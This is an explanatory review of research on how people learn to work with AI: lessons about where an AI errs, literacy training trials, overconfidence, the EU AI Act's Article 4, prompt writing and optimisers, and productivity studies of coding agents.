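Only 25 of the 50 taught participants wrote down the right kind of lesson, for example that the AI was bad at a particular topic. Some wrote rules that were too broad, such as that the AI was good at "people" when it was only good at musicians. The 25 who got the lesson right scored 62.8, and the others scored 53.5. The gap may be partly because more able or attentive participants did better at both tasks. Even participants who wrote accurate lessons often didn't follow them.

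### Turning regions of error into rules

If half the trainees can't state the rule, one remedy is to write it for them. IntegrAI, a 2023 method from Mozannar and colleagues, does this in three steps.

The first step is to collect data on what people do before any training. For the traffic-light detector, 25 people performed the task alone and then with the AI's help, so the researchers could see where people made mistakes and when they relied on the AI.

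The algorithm then converts each case into an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar pictures or texts near each other, and searches for regions where people's habits cost them accuracy. For a region $N$, the gain from a new rule is

$$G(N) = \sum_{i \in N} \bigl[\,\ell(\text{habit on case } i) - \ell(\text{rule on case } i)\,\bigr]$$

where $\ell$ is 1 for a wrong final answer and 0 for a right one. A region must be large enough to matter but small enough to describe, and most cases in it must call for the same action. This focuses the lessons on mistakes that people would otherwise make. A region where the AI fails, but where everyone already ignores it, offers no gain.

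In the last step, a language model describes the region in plain words. It writes a first description from 15 cases inside the region and five outside. The algorithm then looks for counterexamples, the outside case that best fits the description and the inside case that fits it worst, and the model revises its description. For one set of night-time road pictures, the first description mentioned a highway and the weather but not that the road was empty. After the algorithm found a counterexample, a picture of a busy city street, the final description specified a "clear and uncongested highway".

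Mozannar and colleagues tested the lessons on spotting traffic lights in blurred photographs and on answering multiple-choice exam questions with advice from GPT-3.5. Some participants also saw recommendations during the test, such as ignoring the AI on a given case. The traffic-light study had about 50 people in each condition, and everyone received the human-AI card.

| Condition | Accuracy, traffic lights | Accuracy, exam questions |
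|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| Person alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| Person with AI, no lessons | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| Person with AI, after lessons | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| Lessons and recommendations | 79.9% | 73.7% |
| Recommendations only | 81.4% | 69.8% |
| Simpler lessons, regions found by another method | 80.4% | not tested |

Lessons improved accuracy on traffic lights by 5.4 percentage points, the only statistically significant improvement over working with the AI without training. People also decided faster, in 5.9 seconds instead of 7.8. But the 2.2-point lead over the simpler lessons could be due to chance, so the study doesn't establish that the plain-language rules caused the improvement.

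Lessons had no effect on the exam questions. GPT-3.5 often stated in its explanations that it could not answer, so people could already tell when to be careful. People were also 20 points less accurate than the AI, so even a user who knew which answers to reject would often have had no better answer. Showing recommendations without lessons added about six seconds per question and may have lowered accuracy, although the drop was not significant after correction for multiple tests.

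In both studies the test followed directly after the lessons, so neither shows how long the learning lasts.

### Trials of AI literacy training

Literacy training has a broader aim, and its results are less clear. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan from June to August 2025. According to AI-Rx, a healthcare newsletter, 44 doctors first completed 20 hours of training on how language models work and how to spot their errors. They then diagnosed six cases and could consult ChatGPT's suggestions. For half of the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into the suggestions for three of the cases. The wrong suggestions misled doctors despite the training.

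Training did not eliminate automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine's advice, among the doctors in this trial. The trial can't show whether training reduced the bias, because every doctor had taken the course and the randomisation only decided who saw errors. The newsletter's conclusion that training doesn't prevent automation bias therefore goes further than the evidence.

In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) randomly assigned undergraduates to study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay with or without AI, then take tests without it. AI access raised their scores, and a smaller gain remained a week later. The gain lasted among students who had used AI as a tutor and faded among those who had it write for them. Using AI as a tutor is therefore a plausible habit for a literacy course to teach, though the experiment varied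 access to AI rather than training, and students who choose to work that way may differ in other respects.

*Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) compared French middle-school pupils who attended a two-hour workshop with pupils who didn't. The researchers assigned whole classes according to the timetable, so the study was not randomised. The workshop explained how chatbots generate text and why a fluent answer can be wrong. Pupils also practised predicting whether a prompt would work, judging the reply, and deciding whether to continue.

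Two days later, 116 pupils aged 13 to 15 used a chatbot to solve six science problems. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, but half the prompts left out important information. Pupils who had attended the workshop accepted these poor prompts 51.5% of the time, compared with 66.7% for the other pupils. When they accepted one, they asked a follow-up question 59.2% of the time, compared with 27.9% for the others. Their final answers were also modestly better.

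Some of this may be general wariness. The workshop group also accepted slightly fewer of the good prompts (74.4% against 79.2%), and the study could not show that the drop in acceptance was specific to the bad ones. The difference in follow-up questions is more encouraging, because asking one takes little effort even when the first answer was right. But 27 pupils who attended the workshop missed the test, which makes the groups less comparable, and the study included no later test.

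### Knowing about AI and judging one's own work

People also need to know how well they are doing with AI, since someone who thinks her results are excellent has little reason to check them. In Fernandes, Villa and colleagues' *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (2024), 246 people worked on 20 logic problems from the American law school admission test and had to consult ChatGPT at least once on each. On average, they got 13.0 right but thought they had got 16.5. ChatGPT probably helped, since an earlier sample of 3,543 people averaged 9.5 without AI, but ChatGPT alone scored slightly higher than the participants, at 13.7.

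Their confidence on individual problems was hardly more informative. On a scale from 0 to 100, it averaged 82 for right answers and 77 for wrong ones. The AUC was 0.62, about as poor as the readers' in Steyvers and colleagues' experiments.

People with higher AI literacy scores judged their own performance less accurately. Those who reported more technical knowledge were more confident, and their judgments were less accurate. The study can't show whether learning about AI makes people overconfident, because it didn't assign participants to learn more or less about it. Participants also rated their own AI literacy, and they did so after working on the problems. People who rate themselves generously might have overrated both their literacy and their performance, and thinking the test had gone well might have raised their literacy ratings. In the French school study, pupils' self-ratings also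 didn't reliably predict how well they used the chatbot.

Another explanation is that participants overrated ChatGPT. Afterwards, they guessed that it would have solved 17.7 problems on its own, four more than it did. Someone who believed that and mostly followed its advice would reasonably expect to score around 17. If people who know more about AI also think more highly of ChatGPT, they would overestimate their own scores by more. The remedy would then be to tell people accurately how well this tool does on this kind of task, as onboarding does. That information would need updating, because newer models are much better at such problems and an estimate of 17 could now be too low.

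The ease of using AI may also mislead people. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) suggests that quick, fluent answers remove the feeling of difficulty that normally prompts people to check their work. Technical knowledge wouldn't restore that feeling. Robin Welsch, one of the researchers on the logic-problem study, says in Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* that AI literacy "might be very technical" and of little help in working with AI.

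Knowing the subject may protect people from bad AI advice better than knowing about AI does. In *AI Knows Best?*, lay participants over-relied more than tutors in most conditions with AI suggestions. *Students' Reliance on AI in Higher Education* (2025) found that students who knew more about programming used AI advice more effectively (a correlation of 0.37). In the invented example above, if untrained users were right in 80% of the cases where they rejected the advice, instead of 60%, they would get 83.2 right. That is almost as many as with selective training, without changing which advice they accept.

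### What Article 4 of the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, requires some training. Article 4 originally required organisations that provide or deploy AI systems to ensure that their staff were AI-literate. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed encouraging AI literacy instead of requiring it, according to Digital Watch's *AI Act strengthens training rules despite 2025 Digital Omnibus reforms*.

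The EU changed the proposal before adopting it, keeping a duty on organisations but weakening it. Under the European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), providers and deployers must "take measures to support the development of AI literacy" among their staff and others who operate AI systems on their behalf, but do not have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. The change took effect on 27 July 2026, according to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*. The regulation's preamble explains that a stricter duty would not suit every organisation and would burden smaller ones in particular.

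The measures Article 4 requires must take into account what people already know, the context in which they will use the AI systems, and the people affected. This favours training people on particular tools over giving everyone the same course. The Commission must also publish practical examples of how to comply. But Article 4 does not require organisations to test whether staff accept fewer wrong answers after training, or whether they have started rejecting correct ones.

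## Learning to write prompts, and what software can take over

Writing precise prompts is one of the habits that AI literacy courses try to teach. Whether it is worth teaching depends on how much of the job software will take over.

Early studies found that most people wrote prompts badly. *Why Johnny Can't Prompt* (Zamfirescu-Pereira, Wong and colleagues, 2023) studied how people without AI expertise design prompts. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) reports that novices in that study tended to over-generalise from single failures. After one bad reply, they threw out prompts that might have worked well overall, even though their software let them test prompts systematically.

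*Why and When LLM-Based Assistants Can Go Wrong* (2024) reports a similar problem among 16 people who asked a chatbot for help with software. Only two broke the task into steps in their prompts and got the output they wanted. One participant thought the chatbot worked like a search engine. Participants called the guidelines on prompting "not necessary" because they found it faster to keep rewording their own prompts.

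Models have improved since then, and writing prompts is now difficult for a different reason. Lee and Kahng (2026), in *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution*, interviewed five people who build applications on language models. The interviewees said the models were often "good enough", and that the harder job was getting an organisation's policies and exceptions into the prompt.

The table splits prompting into five parts. Its example is a moderator who wants a model to remove insults from a small online forum but leave friendly teasing alone.

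| Part | What the moderator might do | What software can take over | What is left for her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording tricks | Repeat the instruction, or call the model an expert moderator | Most of it | Setting the tone |
| Goal and standards | Explain which teasing is friendly | Suggesting criteria and borderline cases | Deciding those cases |
| Context | Paste in the forum's rules and slang | Finding it, if a record exists | Writing down what nobody has recorded |
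| Breaking up work | Ask for a list of suspect posts, then a verdict on each | Much of it | Choosing when to step in |
| Checking results | Read a sample of removed posts | Checks with a clear right answer | Judging whether this is what she wanted |

### Wording tricks

Perhaps the simplest trick is to paste in the whole prompt twice. *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs* (Leviathan, Kalman and Matias, 2025) explains why this might work. Language models process text in order, so if the answer options come before the question, the model processes the options before it reaches the question. Everything in the second copy follows a full copy of the prompt, so the model can use the question when it processes the options again.

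Researchers tested prompt repetition on seven models in early 2025. Without step-by-step reasoning, repetition gave significantly better results in 47 of 70 tests and worse results in none. It raised Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite's accuracy at finding the 25th name in a list from 21% to 97%. When the models were told to reason step by step, repetition helped in only five of 28 tests and hurt in one. Models that reason step by step often begin by restating the request, which already does much of what repeating the prompt does.

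Software has also begun to break tasks into steps. "Think step by step" was once a well-known addition to prompts, but reasoning models now do this without being asked. Coding agents also plan their own steps, although programmers still have to decide which work to give them.

Giving the model a role, such as an expert moderator, can still help with the tone and presentation of its replies, according to Knowledge at Wharton.

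Wording also still has some effect on content. *How to Ask the AI* (2026), a survey of prompting research, notes that slight rephrasing can change a model's answer, but so can sending the same prompt again. This makes it hard for users to learn which wording works. Suppose one prompt succeeds 60% of the time and a better one 70%. If a user tries each once, there is a 54% chance that both succeed or both fail, and an 18% chance that only the worse prompt succeeds. The novices who judged a prompt on one reply had very little evidence.

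### How much of the gain comes from users

When a better model arrives, results improve partly because of the model and partly because people use it differently. *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (Jahani, Manning and colleagues, 2026) separated these two effects in two experiments with 3,750 participants and nearly 37,000 prompts.

Each participant used one of three image generators, assigned at random: DALL-E 2, the newer DALL-E 3, or DALL-E 3 with software that rewrote the prompts. Participants did not know which one they had. They had up to 25 minutes to submit at least ten prompts, and earned $4, plus $8 if their best image was in the top fifth. The generators had no memory of earlier prompts, so every prompt had to work by itself.

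In the first experiment, participants wrote prompts to try to reproduce a target image. The researchers generated ten images from each prompt and measured their average similarity to the target using CLIP, a neural network that represents similar images with similar lists of numbers.

In the second experiment, participants designed a logo from a short brief, with no target to match. One brief, for a family-owned brewery in Vermont, required a pine tree, hops and barley. GPT-4.1 nano, a small language model, judged nearly 21 million pairs of logos, and the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method, turned the wins and losses into scores. The researchers also tried human judges, but people disagreed too much to give stable scores, so "quality" in the logo task means quality as judged by a language model.

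To find the users' share of the gain, the researchers replayed the prompts written for DALL-E 2 on DALL-E 3. Let $Q(m, p)$ be the average quality that model $m$ produces from prompts $p$. With $p_2$ for the prompts written on DALL-E 2 and $p_3$ for those written on DALL-E 3, the total gain is

$$Q(3,p_3)-Q(2,p_2)=\underbrace{Q(3,p_2)-Q(2,p_2)}_{\text{model's share}}+\underbrace{Q(3,p_3)-Q(3,p_2)}_{\text{users' share}}$$

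An ordinary comparison of the two groups gives only $Q(2,p_2)$ and $Q(3,p_3)$. The replay adds $Q(3,p_2)$, the quality people would get if they switched to the newer model but kept prompting as before. Because the researchers assigned models at random, differences between the two sets of prompts should come from the models people were using.

| | Copying an image | Designing a logo |
|---|---|---|
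| Participants | 1,893 | 1,857 |
| Date | December 2023 | June to July 2025 |
| Total gain from DALL-E 3 | 0.0164 (0.19 standard deviations) | 0.8075 (0.57 standard deviations) |
| Model's share | 51% | 93% |
| Users' share | 48% | 7% |
| Effect of automatic rewriting | Removed 58% of the gain | Added 3.2%, not statistically significant |

In both tasks, people using DALL-E 3 wrote prompts about 24% longer and reused more of their previous prompt. The extra length helped when they had an image to match but made little difference on the logo task, where the part of the gain attributable to users was not statistically significant.

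The estimate that users account for half of the total gain in copying is imprecise. Its p-value (0.024) implies a 95% confidence interval from about 6% to 90%. The logo result is more certain, since a similar calculation puts the users' share at no more than about 16%.

The split also depends on whether the new model or the new prompts come first. Prompts written for DALL-E 3 did not significantly improve the images when the researchers replayed them on DALL-E 2. On that model, the new prompts would account for only about 12% of the total gain. So about 36% of the gain on this task required both the better model and the new prompts, and that part could be credited to either the model or the users.

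The users' share fell from 48% for copying to 7% for logos mostly because the model's own contribution was larger, rising from about 0.10 to 0.53 standard deviations. The gain from adapted prompts fell proportionally less than the users' share, from about 0.09 to 0.04 standard deviations. This comparison is rough because the measures are different. Jahani and colleagues attribute the contrast to the type of task, which is plausible, but the experiments were also 18 months apart and scored differently.

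They also offer a simple theory of how much effort people should put into prompts. If $\theta$ is the model's capacity, $s$ the user's skill, $x$ her effort and $k$ the cost of each unit of effort, she chooses $x$ to maximise

$$1-e^{-\theta s x}-kx, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad x^*=\frac{1}{\theta s}\ln\frac{\theta s}{k}$$

When effort is only a small burden, this formula implies that people should put in less effort as models improve. With $s=1$ and $k=0.01$, for example, raising $\theta$ from 0.5 to 0.8 lowers the best effort from 7.8 to 5.5. Participants instead wrote longer prompts, perhaps because they had to submit ten and could win a bonus by outdoing others. At home, people can stop once they have a good enough picture, so they may well put in less effort.

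In both experiments, the better model improved weaker results most, mainly because of the model itself rather than changes in people's prompts. The study did not detect a difference in how much adapted prompts helped stronger and weaker results. It tested only one upgrade between two image generators that are now old, and each person took part in one short session, so its percentages are poor guides to what happens when people use a chatbot for months.

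### When software rewrites the prompt

By default, when developers used DALL-E 3, GPT-4 rephrased the prompt or added detail before passing it to the image generator. On the copying task, this removed 58% of DALL-E 3's advantage over DALL-E 2 (95% confidence interval 40% to 76%), because the rewriting, which seemed designed to make images richer, often added details that made the image less like the target.

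Rewriting prompts worked better for logos, because a richer image could still satisfy the brief. Its effect on them was not statistically significant, with a confidence interval from a 5.6% loss to a 12.1% gain.

Jahani and colleagues first released their work in April 2025 with only the copying task, and concluded that automatic rewriting could not replicate what users did. After the logo experiment, they concluded more narrowly that rewriting can help or harm, depending on whether it fits the user's aim. They tested only one rewriter, which could not learn from the finished images. Hidden rewriting can also make it harder for users to learn, because someone who changes one phrase can't tell whether the new picture reflects her change or the software's.

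### Prompts written by optimisers

Prompt optimisers improve prompts by testing them and measuring the results. Early ones, such as APE and OPRO, had a language model propose many instructions and kept those that scored highest. Newer tools, including GEPA and TextGrad, give a language model examples of what went wrong and ask it to revise the prompt.

Singhal, Maamari and Tambwekar (2026), in *RLPE*, go further and train a model to write prompts. Their "advisor", a fairly small model with nine billion parameters, receives ten questions that another model has attempted, that model's answers, and whether each was right. It then writes a new prompt for the other model. The training software tries the prompt on the same ten questions and rewards the advisor according to how many the other model now gets right. The finished prompt works for new questions without the advisor.

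The researchers trained a separate advisor for each of three benchmarks. They compared each advisor's prompts with those written by its untrained version and by two leading models, all working from the same instructions.

| Who wrote the prompt | Enigmata (puzzles) | BIG-Bench Extra Hard (reasoning) | PlanBench (planning) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (basic prompt) | 34.8% | 15.3% | 5.2% |
| Untrained advisor | 40.3% | 19.7% | 22.3% |
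| Trained advisor | 51.6% | 27.5% | 46.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.8% | 23.0% | 43.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 41.4% | 22.2% | 58.1% |

The trained advisor also beat GEPA and TextGrad on the first two benchmarks but not on the third. These large gains suggest that software can learn to write prompts for well-defined tasks. But the model answering the questions was itself small and set to low reasoning effort, and Singhal and colleagues chose the benchmarks because more reasoning raised scores on them. A stronger model might not need some of the instructions in the prompts. When the advisors revised their own prompts, most gained less than three points, so repeating the process did not keep producing improvements.

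The method also needs a program that can mark every answer right or wrong, such as those available for block-stacking puzzles. The forum moderator would first have to label a set of posts, and the optimiser would then learn whatever those labels reward.

Individual tastes are harder for an optimiser to learn. In *Prompt-Space Meta-Learning Does Not Transfer Across Users*, Byrne, Dylan and colleagues (2026) tried to use an optimiser to improve a shared instruction for turning any user's history into a short profile. A language model then used the profile to predict how that person would categorise or rate new items. On two benchmarks, with 200 new users each, the optimised instruction did no better than the handwritten one it started from.

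Part of the problem was the score the optimiser was designed to raise. It hardly changed when the researchers deliberately paired users with other people's histories, so a higher score did not show that the instruction fitted each person better. Byrne and colleagues call the score "statistically invariant" to this swap, but their test had too few users to support that claim. On the categorisation task, the confidence interval for the difference ran from −5 to +12 percentage points.

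Retrieving the user's past ratings and adding them to the prompt worked significantly better on the rating task. Software can therefore supply some of the context for users if they have left a useful record.

### Criteria drift

The rewriter and the optimisers all rely on the user already knowing what she wants. But people tend to revise their standards as they look at outputs. Shankar and colleagues called this *criteria drift* after watching nine practitioners use EvalGen, a tool for building automatic checks on a model's answers.

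EvalGen suggests criteria, such as a length limit, and writes several possible checks for each. Meanwhile, the user marks sample answers as good or bad. The tool then keeps the checks whose pass or fail results best match the user's marks.

Practitioners needed criteria to mark the answers, but marking helped them work out their criteria. Some went back and changed earlier marks. Letting people start by marking answers didn't solve the problem, because they kept refining their criteria as they saw more answers.

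The forum moderator might ask a model to remove all insults, then see that it has deleted a post in which a member makes fun of himself. She decides only then that jokes about oneself are fine. No rewriter could have recovered that rule from her first request, because she had not yet decided on the rule. A rewriter could guess it from what other forums allow, and would sometimes be right.

Nine people is a small sample, and not every change of mind is an improvement. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) found similar changes among experts and ordinary users, but raises the question of whether their criteria had really changed or they were reacting to the particular outputs in front of them. Some earlier criteria became less prominent as new ones appeared. For example, someone who has just read three long-winded drafts may add a criterion about length and forget one about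 accuracy.

Standards can also shift over longer periods. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025), researchers tuned a system for generating research ideas to match one round of human ratings, then collected a second round. They tracked how the rating of a control idea changed between rounds to distinguish improvement in the ideas from a change in the raters' standards. Without such a correction, a system can appear to improve because its judges have become more generous.

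One practical response is to develop the prompt and its tests together. In Lee and Kahng's system, the software proposes posts that the current prompt might handle badly. The user marks a wrong decision and explains it in a sentence, and the software generates similar cases to test how widely her reason applies. She then revises the prompt and checks it against every case she has collected. In a study with 16 people, those using this system wrote more detailed instructions and built larger test sets than those using a simpler tool. The software finds many of the test cases, but the user still decides what counts as a mistake.

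### A passing skill or a lasting one

There is a good case that prompting is a temporary skill. Participants in Jahani and colleagues' study adapted their prompts through trial and error in under half an hour, without training. Reasoning models have made some wording tricks redundant, and on some tasks a small trained model can write better prompts than far larger models can. Prompts can also stop working when a model changes, so a course on them may be out of date within months. On this view, people will still need to know what they want, but that isn't really a prompting skill, and software could draw it out by asking questions or showing a few drafts.

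The opposing view is that prompting is becoming the skill of specifying work, which grows more valuable as models improve. *Compass vs Railway Tracks* (2026) argues that communicating intent precisely becomes more important as people give AI larger problems to work on independently. A misunderstanding in a chat takes a few seconds to correct, but an AI system that works alone for hours can do a lot of work based on one wrong assumption. A better model will carry out a vague specification more competently, but that does little good if it is working toward the wrong goal. Users often respond by writing long specifications, sometimes called "mega-prompts".

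David Holtz, one of the researchers on the image experiments, similarly told Columbia Business School that "we need to be constantly updating the way we interact with the models" to get the most from them.

Much of the disagreement is about how well software can draw out a person's goals. It hardly needs to for a picture of a sunset, because most people want roughly the same thing. The forum's rules on teasing depend on a community the model has no information about and on decisions the moderator hasn't made yet. The evidence favours training people for work of this kind, but it suggests that learning to brief, review early drafts and record exceptions would be more useful than memorising phrases. Much of that depends on knowing the subject. People also change their criteria so often that they need to see results, even if they have written a long specification.

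### Do experienced users get better results?

If prompting is a skill that people build up over time, experienced users should do better than new ones. In Anthropic's data from February 2026, people who had used Claude for at least six months did better than newer users by about 5 percentage points before any controls, about 4 after statistical controls, and about 3 when both groups were doing the same narrowly defined task.

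Longer-standing users were also more likely to refine results over several turns and less likely to hand over a whole task with a single instruction. This is consistent with people learning to specify work by reviewing it, but these users may have differed from newer users from the start, since they also used Claude more for work and wrote prompts that took more education to understand.

Dropouts alone could account for much of the gap. Suppose half of all new users succeed in 40% of their conversations, the other half succeed in 60%, and nobody improves. New users average 50%. If half of the weaker group leaves within six months and everyone else stays, the remaining users average 53.3%. This 3.3-point gap is about the size of the one Anthropic found, and it involves no learning. Controlling for the task would not remove it, because it comes from differences between people.

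Researchers could avoid this problem by following the same people from the day they sign up, although they would have to keep the models fixed or account for upgrades in the analysis. Such a study could also help settle whether skill at prompting will remain useful. If experience mostly teaches wording tricks, the advantage of long-standing users should shrink as models improve. If it teaches people to specify what they want done, the advantage should last and be largest on long tasks with unusual requirements.

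## How programmers change their work around coding agents

Programming offers some of the best evidence on how people brief an AI system and check its work, because programmers' tools keep dated records of who changed what. In 2022, programmers using GitHub Copilot typed code while the tool suggested the next few lines. They read each suggestion, accepted or rejected it, and ran the program themselves. A *coding agent*, by contrast, is an AI system that plans, writes, runs and revises code over many steps on a person's instruction. The programmer mostly decides what she wants and judges the result.

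Quispe and Xu (2026), in *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers*, write that coding agents arrived for most programmers between November 2024 and May 2025. Success rates on benchmarks of real software problems rose from 2% in late 2023 to over 70% by May 2025.

### Assigning and checking

Suppose a programmer has to fix how an online shop rounds sales tax. She describes the fault to a coding agent, names the files it may change, and lists the tests the fix must pass. While the agent works, she gives a second agent another job or reviews a colleague's code. Later she reads the fix, asks for corrections, and submits it as a *pull request*, a set of proposed changes that colleagues can inspect before someone merges them into the shared code.

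Much of this task-switching comes from waiting for the agent. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) describes a senior Microsoft engineer who often had to send the agent five to ten clarifying prompts per assignment, and several more to report errors. Each round took 10 to 15 minutes, so one assignment could last two hours. The engineer didn't mind, because "now I can just prompt it and switch to another task".

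Programmers had begun to shift from writing code to checking it before most of them had agents. *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (Vella and Blincoe, 2026) surveyed professional engineers in October 2024 and again in April 2025, and 95 people answered both times. Most participants (82%) said they spent less time writing code. Directing the AI, evaluating its output and correcting its mistakes partly replaced that writing, and Vella and Blincoe propose calling this *supervisory engineering work*. Participants felt more productive, but their reports of concentration and mental effort got worse. These findings are all self-reported, and programmers have often misjudged their own speed.

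Programmers also write more for agents to read. Many projects now include an instruction file that tells an agent how the code is organised and which rules to follow. *Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?* (Fares and Herbold, 2026) shows why this can work better than relying on people to ask for help. On two days, eight weeks apart, the researchers observed four engineers who program industrial robots. On the first day, the engineers could call up prepared instructions for common jobs, such as reversing a robot's path, but they mostly ignored these and used the agent like a chatbot, even for trivial edits. For the second day, the researchers gave the agent an instruction file and a programming manual that it consulted automatically.

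The engineers' results with the agent improved, especially in following the company's coding standards. Both the engineers and the agent's setup had changed, so the study can't show which change mattered more. This comes close to co-adaptation, except that researchers adapted the agent by hand. Even after these changes, the agent didn't make the engineers faster overall and helped only with highly repetitive code.

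Agents also change what people attempt. Quispe and Xu followed 5,346 GitHub users and dated each one's first recorded use of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. In that month, the average number of programming languages a person worked in rose by 2.5, from 0.9. About two-thirds of the rise remained when the researchers excluded all code labelled as Claude's, although people can remove the label. Quispe and Xu note that producing code in a new language is different from learning it. Some programmers probably adopted the agent because they already had a project in an unfamiliar language.

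Programmers vary in how closely they check agents' work. In *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?*, Cynthia, Das and Roy (2026) studied 9,427 agent-written pull requests from open-source projects, up to August 2025. Of the 6,819 that developers merged, only 1,501 (22%) had any review comments. Developers may still have reviewed the rest, since a reviewer can read code carefully without commenting. On average, developers accepted 74% of pull requests without modifying them.

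The most experienced fifth of contributors used agents mainly for documentation and tests. Less experienced contributors used them more evenly across tasks, including bug fixes and new features. They were also more likely to merge code without running any automatic checks.

### METR's trials and the missing comparison group

It is surprisingly hard to tell whether this way of working saves time. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has tried several methods.

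| When | Who | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| February to June 2025 | 16 experienced developers | Their own tasks, with and without AI | 19% longer with AI (interval +2% to +39%) |
| From August 2025 | 10 of the same developers | Same | 18% less time with AI (−38% to +9%) |
| From August 2025 | 47 new developers | Same | 4% less time with AI (−15% to +9%) |
| February to April 2026 | 349 technical workers | Their own estimates of work with and without AI | 1.4 to 2 times the value, 3 times the speed |
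| Reported November 2026 | Participants in a pilot | A newer AI model against an older one, on one task | 1.8 times as fast |

In the early-2025 trial, open-source developers listed tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. The developers were slower with AI but estimated afterwards that it had cut their time by 20%. Fortune reported that the result surprised the researchers too.

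Starting in August 2025, METR repeated the experiment with newer tools and over 800 tasks. Both estimates now favoured AI, but their confidence intervals still included no effect. METR called this signal unreliable and announced that it would change the experiment's design (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026, *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*).

The main problem for METR's study was that developers had got used to AI. Some refused to join because they would have had to do half their work without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged people too. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they withheld some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided any task that would take two hours with AI and 20 without. Others submitted tasks but didn't finish the ones METR had said to do without AI. Developers who ran agents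 in the background while doing something else also found it hard to say how long a task had taken.

Withheld tasks can greatly distort an experiment's estimate of how much time AI saves. In an invented example, a developer has 100 tasks that would each take five hours by hand. AI cuts 80 of them to 4.8 hours each and the other 20 to one hour each. If she submits them all, AI cuts the total from 500 hours to 404, a saving of 19%. If she withholds the 20 that suit AI best, the measured saving is 4%. Random assignment doesn't correct this, because it covers only the tasks she submits, and AI hardly helps with those.

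There is some sign of this in the real data. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), a reanalysis, estimated a speed-up of 6% overall and 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. If developers withheld mostly tasks of that kind, METR's estimates are too low, as METR believes.

Habit could also bias the results the other way. One participant compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to Uber. Someone out of practice may be slower without AI than she was in 2024, so the comparison would overstate how much AI improves on her old way of working. Paying people more might persuade them to submit all their tasks, but it can't restore their earlier habits. The tasks done without AI gave a reasonable picture of ordinary programming in early 2025, but for many developers they no longer did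 by the end of the year.

METR then asked people for their own estimates. In its survey, METR (2026) asked separately how much faster people worked with AI and how much more valuable their work was. Answers about speed were higher, and there is a good reason for this. When AI makes some tasks cheap, people do more of them, including tasks they would never have bothered with before. In a note on this effect, METR (2026) argues that, for people who divide their time sensibly,

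$$U_{\text{old}} \leq V \leq U_{\text{new}}$$

Here $U_{\text{old}}$ is how many times faster AI makes the work programmers did before they had it, $U_{\text{new}}$ is the same for the work they choose now, and $V$ is how many times more valuable their output becomes. Suppose an engineer spends four hours a day writing four documents and four hours writing four pull requests. AI then halves the time for a pull request, so she writes eight in the same four hours. Her old day's work would now take six hours instead of eight, so $U_{\text{old}}$ is about 1.33. Her new day's work would once have taken 12 hours instead of eight, so $U_{\text{new}}$ is 1.5. If the value of her day is $\sqrt{\text{documents} \times \text{pull requests}}$, it rises from 4 to about 5.66, so $V$ is about 1.41.

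The survey's figures are probably too high, even as estimates of value. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied. METR's own staff, who knew about the early-2025 result, reported smaller gains than any other group. METR also examined seven people who reported at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more measures. It could inspect public work from two of them and concluded that both were exaggerating.

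METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) avoids the problem of refusals by letting everyone use AI. Participants had eight hours to make a program for training an AI model run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Nobody could choose a different task. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. The experiment measures the benefit of a better model, but not how the same people would do without AI.

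Another option is to study a whole company. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) needs no comparison group working without AI, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times. METR tentatively credits AI help with about 80% of the acceleration, but these figures measure progress in a company's products, not how long a programmer takes to finish her work.

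### What Microsoft found when its engineers adopted agents

Murphy-Hill and colleagues compared engineers' output across Microsoft without taking tools away from anyone. In early 2026, the company's engineers could use GitHub Copilot CLI, a command-line agent, and some also had Claude Code. The researchers studied active engineers who used either tool in the week starting 5 January. They estimated how many pull requests these engineers would have merged without the tools, based on records going back to October 2024 and the output of colleagues who never used either tool.

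Adopters merged about 24% more pull requests than this estimate over the next 16 weeks (interval 14.5% to 33.7%). The gain was 29% in February and 20% in March and April, a difference that could easily be chance. An earlier study of Cursor, an AI code editor, found instead that gains had disappeared by the third month. To test their method, the researchers reran the analysis as if the rollout had happened in October 2025 and correctly found no effect.

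The method can't rule out that people adopted agents just as they were starting a busy project. People who try a tool in its first week may also be those it suits best, so 24% is a poor forecast for a company that gives agents to everyone. Murphy-Hill and colleagues also compared the same engineers across weeks and found that they merged 50% more pull requests in weeks when they used an agent on at least five days than in weeks when they didn't use one. But a week full of small, easy jobs could cause both the heavy use and the extra pull requests. The researchers disclose that they work for Microsoft, which sells AI tools and owns GitHub.

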